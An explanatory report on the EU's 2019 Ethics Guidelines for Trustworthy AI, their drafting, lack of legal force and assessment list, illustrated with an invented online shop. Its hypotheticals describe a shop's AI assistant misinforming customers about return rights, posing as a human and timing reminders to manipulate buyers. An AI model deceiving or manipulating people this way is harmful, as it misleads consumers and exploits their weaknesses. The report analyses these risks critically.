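# The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and risk to consumers

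## What the 2019 Guidelines are, and what risks AI poses to consumers

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a document of about 40 pages on how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence. A group of independent experts wrote them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws. They were published on 8 April 2019 and are not legally binding. The Guidelines contain seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, safety, transparency and fairness, and a list of questions companies can use to check their own systems.

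In EU law, a consumer is a person acting for purposes outside their trade, business or profession. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a refund is a consumer, and so is someone whose request to pay in instalments is automatically refused. The Guidelines were an early attempt to set EU-wide standards for such AI systems, and several binding EU laws now address many of the same issues.

### Who wrote the Guidelines

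In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that combined more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. Several governments and organisations were already issuing their own AI principles. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), this left companies in the EU unsure which principles to respect, and the Commission wanted a single European text that practitioners could use. Smuha coordinated the group that wrote that text.

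On 14 June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from academia, industry and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), according to *European Commission Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, Launches AI Alliance* (Branigan, 2018). The group had nine months to write ethics guidelines, and it was also to advise the EU and its member states on policy and investment. BEUC, which unites national consumer associations from across Europe, had a seat, as did ANEC, which represents consumers when European bodies write technical standards, and the digital-rights organisation Access Now.

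Companies had many more seats. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobbying associations, compared with four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The membership changed slightly over time. The European Commission (2022) told the European Parliament that the final numbers were 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities.

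Ursula Pachl, BEUC's member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated it. Smuha replies to such complaints that the group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only as a fallback, so that no faction could impose its views. Smuha adds that on the most controversial points the members often did not divide by the interests they represented. But while consensus kept the companies from forcing a sentence into the Guidelines, it also gave any determined bloc a good chance of keeping one out.

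The dispute over "red lines" is the best-known example. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the task of listing uses of AI that Europe should ban. Their list included the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger and Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. The final text has a section on "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger slightly overstated the change when he concluded that no non-negotiable principles remained, since Smuha quotes passages of the final text under which human dignity is not open to balancing, and a system should not proceed in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Consumers still lost something,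 because a customer can check whether a company obeys a flat ban on disguised AI, whereas a duty to weigh concerns leaves the judgment to the company.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 as a working document that did not necessarily reflect each member's view on every point. More than 500 commenters responded over six weeks, and the group changed the text in several places. The draft had aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but the final version covers AI used in Europe wherever its makers are, which matters to consumers who use a lot of foreign software. The group added a section on what to do when principles conflict. It also set up a small legal task force, because many commenters thought the draft blurred the line between law and ethics. In the final version, an AI system must meet three separate conditions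 to be trustworthy. It must be lawful, ethical and robust.

Every member signed the Guidelines, and none used the right to add a dissenting opinion. They agreed on the document as a whole but, according to a note on its first page, do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Metzinger, one of the signatories, called it a compromise "of which I am not proud" in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, but also the best in the world on its subject. BEUC, ANEC and Access Now supported the Guidelines on the day of publication, but said they could only be a first step. "Ethics are not enforceable protections," Pachl said in BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019).

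### What legal force the Guidelines have

The Commission responded on the same day, 8 April 2019, with a communication, a document setting out its policy. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it welcomed the Expert Group's work as valuable input, supported the seven requirements, encouraged companies to apply them and announced a trial of the assessment list. It also stated that the Guidelines are non-binding, but that many existing EU laws, such as those on safety and data protection, already reflected one or more of the requirements.

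*EU legal instruments*, a page on the EU's official law portal, EUR-Lex, explains the fixed list of legal acts in EU law. A regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so a shop must obey it without any further step by its national government. A directive binds member states to reach a result but leaves them some choice of means. Each state writes the directive's content into its national law, which the shop must then obey. The EU's institutions can also adopt recommendations, which are not binding. In *Belgium v Commission*, cited in Godfrey's *EU soft law* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice described the recommendation as a power "to exhort and to persuade".

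The Guidelines have less formal standing than a recommendation. Only the EU's institutions can adopt the acts on that list, and the Expert Group was not an institution. Smuha points out that such groups have no power to make binding rules. The Commission never adopted the Guidelines as its own act, but it welcomed them and endorsed the seven requirements in a communication, which is itself non-binding.

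Lawyers call texts like these soft law, meaning official or semi-official guidance that is not binding but can influence conduct, legislation and courts. *Soft law and challenges to access to justice* includes a definition by the legal scholar Linda Senden that many lawyers rely on. She defines soft law as rules of conduct in instruments that have no binding force but may have indirect legal effects, and that aim at practical effects. The same work describes this definition as rather vague, and it is, because "indirect" has to cover everything from a passing mention in a judgment to a text that decides the case.

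A customer cannot sue a shop for ignoring the Guidelines, and no authority can fine it for that alone. If the shop's conduct also breaks data protection or consumer law, the customer still has the rights those laws provide. The Guidelines address "AI practitioners", a term that covers those who develop, deploy or use AI systems but expressly excludes people who use them as consumers.

Critics objected most sharply to the Guidelines' lack of legal force. Metzinger spoke of "ethics washing", meaning that companies engage in ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. Smuha answered that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so the group that wrote them should not be blamed for that, and that the text disclaims any intention to replace regulation. The record partly supports both. Klöver and Fanta report that the Expert Group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018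 for fear of missing the Guidelines' deadline, and that the delay suited the industry's lobby. The Guidelines thus set the advocates of legislation back some months, but in June 2019 the same group urged the EU in its policy recommendations to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

### What can go wrong for a consumer

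BEUC's *AI Rights for Consumers* (October 2019) set out the dangers at more length but in general terms. An invented business makes them easier to follow. Suppose an online shop sells clothes, electronics and household goods throughout the EU. Its website has an AI assistant that recommends goods, answers questions about returns, and scores each customer who wants to pay by instalments. The shop bought the assistant from a software company, which built it on a third firm's language model (a program that generates text).

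A customer asks an online shop's AI assistant whether she can return a coat she bought in a sale, and it replies that sale items are final. This is false, since EU law allows buyers to withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days, including discounted ones, but she believes it and keeps a coat she does not want. She has been deceived, even if nobody at the shop intended it. So has a customer who mistakes the assistant for a member of staff because it has a human name and a photograph. In its communication, the Commission wanted users to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

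An AI system can manipulate a consumer without saying anything false. Suppose a shop's data show that one customer tends to buy late in the evening, soon after a reminder that stock is running low, so the shop's AI assistant sends him that reminder at eleven at night. The message is true, but its timing exploits a weakness he may not know he has. The Commission's communication mentions this danger as harm from the intentional exploitation of consumer biases.

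The instalment score can discriminate. Suppose it takes account of postcodes because customers in some districts have missed more payments. If most residents of one such district belong to an ethnic minority, they will get worse terms even though the system holds no data on ethnicity. BEUC objected that anti-discrimination laws traditionally concentrate on protected characteristics such as skin colour, while an AI system can sort people by categories that have no direct link to those characteristics. BEUC was also concerned about accurate scores, because a person whom a system correctly classes as poor may be refused a service for that reason.

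Other refusals are mistakes. A scoring system may confuse a customer with someone of the same name who has unpaid debts. The customer gets no reason for the refusal, and the employee who answers his complaint cannot find one either. BEUC wanted people in this position to have the right to an explanation, the right to object and the right to have a human review the case. It wanted these rights to apply even when an employee formally makes the decision using the system's score, because EU data protection law limited its own safeguard to fully automated decisions.

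Customers often lose privacy because a system infers things they haven't disclosed. For example, a woman browses folding cots and asks about trousers with a loose waist, and the shop's software concludes that she is pregnant before she has told her family. The harm is greater if the shop uses that guess in her instalment score. The Commission warned in its communication that records of behaviour can also reveal sexual orientation, religion and political views.

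The goods themselves can also be dangerous. For example, a customer buys an internet-connected heater on the assistant's recommendation. Some months later, a software update disables the automatic cut-off, and the heater overheats and starts a fire. BEUC argued in 2019 that the EU's directives on product safety and product liability did not deal adequately with connected products and software, and that any reform had to account for software that changes after the sale.

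In each of these cases the customer may find no one to hold responsible. The shop may blame the software company, which blames the firm behind the language model, which in turn says the shop chose the settings. The customer has to find out who is right, and perhaps prove it, without access to any of the three systems. Pachl asked who is responsible for a fault when several companies are involved. BEUC proposed holding every professional in the supply chain liable for defects that their own activities had affected, and keeping the rules on proof from blocking victims' claims. The ability to hold a business responsible is also one of three concerns, along with privacy and autonomous choice, in TACD and BEUC's joint statement, *EU and U.S. consumer and digital groups response to the Joint Roadmap*.

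Some of these harms are more serious than others. The Commission compared an AI system that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concluded that the book recommender could be supervised less strictly. In a shop, a poor suggestion for a scarf is trivial, but a wrongful refusal of credit or a dangerous heater is not.

It is harder to say how common any of this was. BEUC's paper advocates new legislation and contains no documented incidents. BEUC also commissioned a survey of 11,500 people in nine member states in late 2019. Agence Europe reported that the survey found little consumer confidence in AI, but people can distrust a technology that has never harmed them. In June 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, consumer associations in 13 EU countries asked their national authorities to investigate generative AI, according to Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in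 13 EU countries call on their authorities*. This request is not evidence of harm either, though Pachl spoke then of "serious concerns" about how such systems might deceive and manipulate people.

### How a text that binds nobody could lower these risks

The Guidelines can protect consumers most simply if companies follow them. For example, before launching an AI system that decides who can pay in instalments, a shop's managers might work through the assessment list, notice that nobody on the staff can explain a refusal, and appoint someone to review refusals. A customer refused because he shares a name with someone in debt would then get his credit, without any change in the law. But this relies on willing companies, and a firm that profits from sending customers late-night reminders has little reason to volunteer.

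Lawmakers can also copy requirements from the Guidelines into a regulation. Reluctant firms then have to comply too, and an authority can penalise them if they do not. The wording of the Guidelines matters because a vague voluntary requirement can become a vague legal duty.

Finally, authorities and courts can use the Guidelines to interpret existing laws. Consumer law contains open-ended standards, such as the care a business owes its customers, and a judge has to decide what such a standard requires of a shop that uses an AI assistant. The Guidelines are a natural reference because they describe good practice and were signed by experts from both industry and consumer organisations. But the judge is free to disregard them, and the Guidelines' influence depends largely on whether a lawyer or an official thinks to mention them.

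## The four principles and seven requirements as protection for consumers

The Guidelines become more concrete with each chapter. The Expert Group set out four ethical principles, turned them into seven requirements for AI systems, and then provided an assessment list. The requirements matter most to consumers because they describe what a company should do.

### Lawful, ethical and robust

According to the European Commission's official web page for the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should comply with all applicable laws and regulations, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust both technically and in its social environment. The Expert Group considered each of these three components necessary but not sufficient on its own. For example, an AI assistant could obey the law and still pester a customer who has refused twice, and a well-meaning manufacturer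 could sell a heater with faulty software.

The Expert Group wrote about ethics and robustness and largely left lawfulness to existing laws, assuming that companies obey them. The cep paper *Ethics Guidelines for AI* noted this limit but still called the text a useful first step. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* objected that the Guidelines "entirely omit the legal component". A shop manager who read the Guidelines, for example, would not learn from them about online buyers' right of withdrawal. If the shop's AI assistant wrongly told customers that they could not return sale items, the manager might see only a fault to fix in the next update and not realise that the shop was denying people a legal right.

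The word "trustworthy" also drew criticism. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft, Loi asked what the word added to "reliable" or "ethical". Metzinger, in the article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, called the idea conceptual nonsense because only humans can be trustworthy. He argued that a dishonest company with robust AI would behave unethically more effectively. He is right about machines, but Smuha describes the three components as demands on the people and processes involved in a system, so a customer can read them as reasons to trust or distrust the shop.

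### Four principles, seven requirements

The Expert Group started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and its December 2018 draft gave an example of how a right leads to a principle, and the principle to something a company can do. Every person has dignity, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives. That freedom depends on informed consent, which requires enough information.

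The principles come partly from medical ethics. The AI4People project had sorted several dozen published principles under four that medical ethicists already used (doing good, doing no harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five in its draft but dropped "do good" from the final text. Consumers lost little, because a general wish to do good does not limit what a company may do to a customer.

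Respect for human autonomy, the principle most relevant to advertising and sales, means that people keep control over their own decisions and that AI systems do not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, and the Expert Group asked for particular care where one side has more power or information, such as between businesses and consumers. Fairness means that people are free from unfair bias and discrimination, and that they can contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability means that a company is open about what a system does and can, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected.

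The Guidelines link each requirement to one or two of these principles. The links are loose, and the Expert Group gave little argument for them. Most of the requirements combine two items from the draft's list of ten, and the only new heading is societal and environmental well-being.

| Requirement | Principle behind it | Headings in the December 2018 draft | Main risk to a consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
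| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Human oversight; respect for human autonomy | Manipulation; mistakes nobody corrects |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Robustness; safety | Wrong answers; dangerous products |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Respect for privacy; data governance | Unwanted inferences |
| Transparency | Explicability | Transparency | Disguised AI; unexplained refusals |
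| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Worse terms for some groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness; prevention of harm | None | Emotional dependence on a system |
| Accountability | Fairness | Accountability | No one to complain to |

### Human agency and oversight

The agency requirement concerns the customer's own choices. Under the Guidelines, people should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system well enough to deal with it, and to challenge it where possible. The Expert Group warned about systems that influence behaviour through processes people may not notice. The shop's late-night stock reminder is one such system. To meet the requirement, the shop could stop timing reminders for when the customer is weakest, or let him choose when he receives messages. In the draft, the group went further and put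 the user's well-being, "as explicitly defined by the user", at the centre of any system meant to help. A shopping assistant built that way would rank goods by the customer's stated budget and needs, even if another ranking would earn the shop more money.

The Guidelines describe three forms of oversight by a company's staff. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. That person can decide not to use the system in some situations, or make sure that staff can override it.

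The choice between them matters a lot to customers because each form catches different mistakes. When the shop's instalment score confuses a man with a debtor of the same name, an employee who checks each refusal might notice that the dates of birth differ, while an analyst who watches weekly refusal rates would see nothing unusual. When postcode stands in for ethnicity, only the analyst can see that one district gets far more refusals than the rest, because the employee sees one plausible refusal at a time. A manager in command could remove postcodes from the score, but only if someone reports the pattern.

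The Expert Group did not say which form of human oversight a credit decision needs. It wrote that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that systems with less human oversight need more testing and stricter governance. This is sensible, but a shop that wants to save money can read it as permission to have nobody in the loop. A human in the loop is also of little use if the employee accepts whatever the score suggests. The draft addressed this by calling for people who work with an AI system to be allowed to deviate from its recommendation. A shop would have to give its complaints staff that power and enough time to use it.

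### Robustness, safety and privacy

Technical robustness covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reproducible results. Consumers would notice the fallback plan most. When a problem occurs, a system can switch from statistical prediction to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. The shop's assistant could answer questions about returns from the written returns policy whenever the language model's answer was uncertain. The heater could have a mechanical cut-off that no software update can disable. When occasional errors are unavoidable, the Expert Group wanted the system to indicate how likely they are.

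Access Now saw a gap in this requirement. Technology companies like to describe abuses as hacks or bugs, it argued, when the incentives that make their algorithms profitable also invite the abuse. A recommendation system that pushes a compulsive shopper towards more purchases may be accurate, secure and reliable, and would then pass a test for faults. The requirement on agency covers this case in principle, but to comply the shop would have to give up revenue, whereas fixing a bug usually takes only engineers' time.

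The privacy requirement covers what a system infers about a person as well as what she has told the shop. It therefore covers the shop software's guess that the woman is pregnant, though she never entered that information anywhere. Under the requirement, the shop should keep the guess from staff who don't need it and should not use it to discriminate against her. The draft contained a broader promise that companies would not use data "against the individuals who provided the data", but the final text rules out only unlawful or unfair discrimination. The difference would matter if the shop used her browsing history to estimate the highest price she would pay. This plainly uses her data against her, but the shop could dispute at length whether it is unfair discrimination.

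### Disclosure and explanation

Under the transparency requirement, a company should document the data and processes behind an AI system's decisions, explain those decisions, and communicate openly about the system. Open communication means that the system should not represent itself as human and that people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The company should also tell them about the system's capabilities and limits.

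The shop would have to remove the assistant's human name and staff photograph, or at least put a clear label next to them. But a later section of the Guidelines, on covert AI, requires only that people know or are "able to request and validate" that they are dealing with an AI system. A shop that relied on this wording could keep the photograph and have the assistant disclose that it is software only when a customer asked, which many customers would never do. A careful company would follow the requirement itself, which is stricter.

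The Guidelines also provide for a human alternative, but only "where needed" to comply with fundamental rights. Someone disputing a credit refusal could make a case for one, but a customer who simply dislikes chatbots probably could not.

Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how an AI system reaches its decisions whenever it has a significant impact on their lives. The explanation should come in time to be useful and suit the person who receives it, so a customer and a regulator should get different ones. A customer refused credit should be told something like "Our records show an unpaid debt of 400 euros from 2017" rather than "your score was too low", so that he can object if the debt belongs to someone else.

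The Guidelines do not define "significant impact". The Expert Group gave inaccurate shopping recommendations as an example of something that raises little ethical concern, and contrasted them with decisions about parole. Refusing to let a customer pay for a coat in instalments falls somewhere in between. The same refusal may be serious for a family that needs a washing machine and has no savings, and the shop usually cannot tell from the order whether a customer is in that position.

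Some models are so complex that nobody can say exactly why they produced a given result. The Guidelines accept substitutes for an explanation in these cases, such as records that allow the decision to be traced, audits, and clear information about what the system can do. An audit may improve the system for later customers, but it does not give the affected customer an explanation he can dispute. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna University of Technology who worked on the text, told Klöver and Fanta that the work had above all shown the need for more research on explainability. Metzinger said the Guidelines gloss over the problem with rhetoric.

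### Unfair bias

Under the fairness requirement, companies should, where possible, remove identifiable and discriminatory bias when they collect data. The Expert Group recognised that bias can come from old prejudices in the records, missing data, or the way programmers build the system. It also recommended recruiting staff from varied backgrounds and consulting the people a system affects.

For the instalment score, this means the shop would have to compare refusal rates and payment records across districts and other groups, even though its data never included ethnicity, and check whether the score treats people with similar finances alike. The draft states that data always carries some kind of bias, even after a company has removed what it can identify. It gives no measure of fairness and no figure above which a gap is too large, so two shops could find the same gap and, in good faith,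 come to opposite conclusions.

The requirement also covers accessibility, which has fewer conceptual problems. People should be able to use an AI product whatever their age, gender or abilities, especially in business-to-consumer services. A shop that replaced its telephone line with a chatbot would have to make sure that blind customers could use it with a screen reader, which is easy to check.

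The requirement on societal and environmental well-being has less to do with ordinary shopping. It partly concerns energy use and the effects of AI on democracy, but the Guidelines also include a warning relevant to consumers, that systems which imitate social contact may change people's relationships and harm their mental health. A company selling a companion chatbot would have to watch for users who become dependent on it, though the Guidelines offer little advice on what to do then.

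### Accountability and redress

Accountability is meant to ensure that companies meet the other requirements. The Guidelines call for systems that auditors can examine and for independent audits of applications that affect fundamental rights, but they do not require companies to publish their business models or intellectual property. They also say that companies should protect whistleblowers and others who report problems, and provide accessible ways to obtain redress when a system causes unjust harm, with particular attention to vulnerable people.

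According to the draft, if a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may put things right, but after discrimination an explanation and an apology may be at least as important. For the shop, redress would mean a refusal notice with the name or number of someone who can reverse the decision, and perhaps compensation if the mistake caused the customer a loss.

Under the fairness principle, customers must also be able to identify who is accountable for a decision. But when the shop, the software company and the maker of the language model blame one another, the Guidelines contain no rule for deciding which of them is accountable. The firms would have to settle that by contract, which the customer would normally never see.

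### When the requirements conflict

The Expert Group recognised that a company cannot always satisfy every requirement at once. When requirements conflict, the company should identify the interests involved, state the conflict openly, judge each option by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and record the reasons for its choice. Someone must answer for the decision and review it later. If no option is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form.

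The Guidelines note that accuracy and explanation may conflict. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 applications to pay by instalments. A complex model would wrongly refuse 300 creditworthy people and could not explain why. A simpler model would wrongly refuse 400 but give each of them a reason. The complex model is more accurate. However, if 100 of those 400 people used the reason they were given to get the decision reversed, both models would leave 300 creditworthy people without credit. If more than 100 did, the simpler model would do less harm.

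So the right choice depends on how many customers complain and succeed, which the shop could find out in a trial. The Guidelines do not direct the shop to this question. They require a reasoned decision, and a manager could make a respectable written case for either model. The procedure does ensure that whoever makes the choice has to sign it. Without the procedure, an engineer might pick the model with the better test score.

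A 2018 decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal is a good real-life test of the Guidelines. The credit company Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring used age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The tribunal prohibited the method. The Guidelines did not yet exist, but following them would have given the company good reason to remove sex and language as obvious sources of discriminatory bias. Residence is less clear, since it may reflect local incomes as well as ethnicity. But a manager convinced that all four factors predicted missed payments could also have kept them and properly documented the choice as a trade-off in favour of accuracy. The tribunal decided the case under anti-discrimination law, which belongs to lawful AI, the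 component that the Guidelines mostly leave aside.

### What happened to the red lines

Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up a list of uses to rule out, and industry members pressed to remove the term "red lines". The change began before the public saw any text. The December draft, on which people commented, already gave the section the softer heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and stated that the members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were.

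Still, the draft was firmer than the final text on several points that affect consumers. It gave them rights to know about AI decision-making, to decide whether to be subject to it, to opt out and to withdraw. The final text keeps the right to know, but calls for a human alternative only where fundamental rights require it. Where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified automatic identification, such as facial recognition, the draft's default assumption was that the person had not consented. A shop with cameras that recognise returning customers would have had to start from that assumption. The final text drops this default, though it still calls for better ways of obtaining consent.

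The final guidelines are weaker than the draft on scoring in one respect and stronger in others. According to the draft, citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This was about the closest it came to a red line, but a later section left room for exceptions by treating large-scale moral scoring by public authorities as a danger, especially if disproportionate. The final text drops the "never" but extends the warning to private companies. It also adds that people who cannot opt out of a score without being disadvantaged should be able to challenge and correct it. This is more useful to a customer with a bad instalment score than a ban that applied only to governments.

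Ethicists as well as industry got passages removed. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section on long-term risks, such as conscious or superintelligent AI, stayed in. The section was cut to a footnote. Smuha reports that public comments on this subject were as irreconcilable as the members' views. Ethicists were on both sides of this dispute, but Pachl and Metzinger both describe pressure from industry in the dispute over red lines.

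### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger thought the loss of the red lines was part of a larger pattern. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders at a conference in Paris that companies had created an "industry" of ethics washing, and he urged universities to take over the debate from them. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he made the same charge against the Guidelines. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

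Metzinger nevertheless thought the text the best in the world on its subject. The two judgments are compatible, because a text can be better than its rivals and still serve as decoration if nobody acts on it. The charge therefore depends largely on what companies and the Commission did afterwards. By July 2021 Metzinger sounded warmer, at least about the project. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German academic magazine, he called the basic European idea exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe a selling point against American and Chinese competitors. In 2019 he had dismissed much the same argument as a story for developing future markets.

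Smuha, who was also involved in the work, wrote that the group went beyond principles because a voluntary text could become an "empty PR-exercise", and that it aimed to give practitioners tools they could use. Companies can indeed act on many of the requirements, but this does not answer the complaint that they can also ignore them. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association Digitaleurope, whom Pachl accused of getting the term "red lines" removed, declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

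A later account comes closer to Metzinger's. Smuha (2025), writing with Karen Yeung, a member of the group, recalls in the chapter *The European Union's AI Act* that the Commission was then resisting calls for new laws, while technology companies promoted voluntary codes to calm public anxiety. But they also note that the group's policy recommendations of June 2019 called for a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung say nobody will ever know whether the recommendations prompted her promise. The ethics debate did not prevent a law, if that is what companies had hoped.

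The red lines took longer. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out its plan for the legislation, which according to the same chapter ignored the advice on unacceptable risks altogether. Two months later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, asked whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf. Metzinger had written in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw red lines for AI. It eventually did so in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

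### The consumer groups' answer

BEUC, ANEC and Access Now had signed the Guidelines and supported them in public, so their objection was to going no further. Access Now saw value in the text because the Expert Group had based its principles on the EU's Charter, which it said would make it easier for lawmakers to turn them into binding rules later. But it criticised the process, complaining of a business majority in the group, though businesses and their lobbying associations held exactly half the seats.

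The three organisations asked the Commission to map the laws that already apply to AI, find the gaps and update the laws where necessary, particularly on safety, liability, consumer protection and data protection. They also asked it to check whether authorities could enforce these laws, including whether people could obtain redress, and to create new consumer rights to make algorithms transparent, fair and accountable. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC added in BEUC's press release that AI systems change over time, so static laws, technical standards and enforcement procedures had to change as well.

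The case of the man refused credit because of someone else's debt shows most clearly how a legal right differs from the Guidelines. Under the redress requirement, the shop should have a way for him to complain. If it has none, he could go to a regulator or a court only if he had a legal right to do so. This is why the three groups wanted legislation even though they agreed with most of the text.

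Access Now had a related worry about the assessment list. The Expert Group had insisted that ethics is not a matter of ticking boxes. Access Now replied that open reflection is appropriate only after a company has completed every check for legal and human rights compliance, and that companies first needed to know what those checks were.

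## How a company checks itself against the assessment list

The third chapter of the Guidelines turns the seven requirements into questions a company can ask itself about an AI system it is building, buying or using. The Expert Group presented a trial version of this list in April 2019 and the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. A shop that answers the questions carefully can find most of the risks to its customers, but the shop judges its own answers.

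### The trial and the final version

The trial of the assessment list ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 300 organisations had offered to take part when it opened, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). Near the end, the law firm Reed Smith, in *Is your AI trustworthy?*, reported over 450 registrations. Some of those who registered probably didn't take part, since the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* puts the number of participants at more than 350.

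Participants could fill in an online questionnaire, which had one version for technical people and one for everyone else. They could also post examples of good practice on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum, or volunteer for an interview. Interviewers spoke to 50 companies from different sectors and countries. In *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020), Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht, who took part in the trial, count 131 questions in the first list. They concluded from the interviews that companies needed tools and methods as well as questions. For example, a question about bias is of little help to a team that has no way of measuring it.

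The Expert Group sorted the complaints into feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules on the website of the finished tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In response, it shortened the list, removed overlaps, made the wording more consistent, and let companies skip questions that do not apply to their systems. It also separated legal duties from advice, for example by noting in the privacy section that some of the listed measures are mandatory under the General Data Protection Regulation. This helps consumers because a manager who knows that a step is compulsory is less likely to cut it to save money.

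The list probably shrank less than the published counts suggest. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, gives the final number of questions as 63, down from 131, but that count leaves out dozens of sub-questions. The Expert Group also wanted fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation, but companies must still judge whether they have made people "adequately" aware of an automated decision and given them "appropriate" training material.

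### The procedure

The Expert Group published the final text, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), on 17 July 2020, together with a prototype web tool built by a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland. The list recommends answering the questions as a team that includes designers, developers, data scientists, purchasing and legal staff, managers, and the employees who will work with the system. The online shop bought its assistant, so its team would include the manager who signed the contract, along with someone from the complaints desk, who knows what customers are unhappy about. The team would also need help from the software company, which has no obligation to provide it.

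Before starting the list, the team should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Expert Group suggests questions on discrimination, children, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. Its grounds of discrimination include property as well as sex, race and language, so the shop should ask whether its instalment score shuts out poorer customers. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that private companies rarely carry out such assessments and that the web tool does not include one. The tool would therefore give a shop the same marks whether it found that its score discriminates or never checked.

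The questions themselves follow the seven requirements. The last column of this table shows who could answer them for the shop.

| Requirement | What the questions cover | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Confusion between human and machine, over-reliance, addiction, manipulation; training of overseers; a way to stop the system | Marketing, customer service |
| Technical robustness and safety | Attacks, faults, accuracy, fallback plans, changes that call for a new review | Mostly the software company |
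| Privacy and data governance | Personal data in training and use, the right to object, limits on access | Legal staff, software company |
| Transparency | Records behind each decision, explanations, whether users understand them | Software company, customer service |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Tests for bias, the definition of fairness, access for disabled people | Data analysts, if they can run tests |
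| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use, jobs and skills, democracy | Management, software company |
| Accountability | Audits, risk training, channels for reporting problems, redress | Management, legal staff |

The web tool uses a colour code, which the Expert Group explains in *How to complete ALTAI*. Questions on a white background ask for a description of the system, and the answers to blue questions produce recommendations. Red text marks where the company rates its own compliance. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale as 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").

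At the end, the company gets a spider-web diagram, with one arm for each requirement, and a list of recommendations. It should use them to decide what to improve, and record its reasons when two requirements conflict. The accountability section also includes a question about whether the company has a process for continuously checking the system against the list, so a single session before launch is not enough.

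### The shop's assistant, question by question

The questions that follow come from ALTAI, and the shop's answers are invented.

The shop finds that it has done nothing to stop customers from relying too heavily on the assistant. The team assumed that people would check the returns page, but the complaints desk has letters from customers who believed the assistant's false answer about sale items. So the shop changes its returns form to accept any order still within the fourteen days, whatever the assistant has told the customer, and puts a link to the form under every answer about returns.

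The next question is "Did you take measures to mitigate the risk of manipulation?" The shop sends stock reminders late at night and has taken no such measures. It decides to send all reminders at midday and deletes individual buying times from the data the reminder software uses. However, a company only has to answer this question if it thinks manipulation is possible or likely, so a marketing manager who sincerely sees the reminders as a service would skip it.

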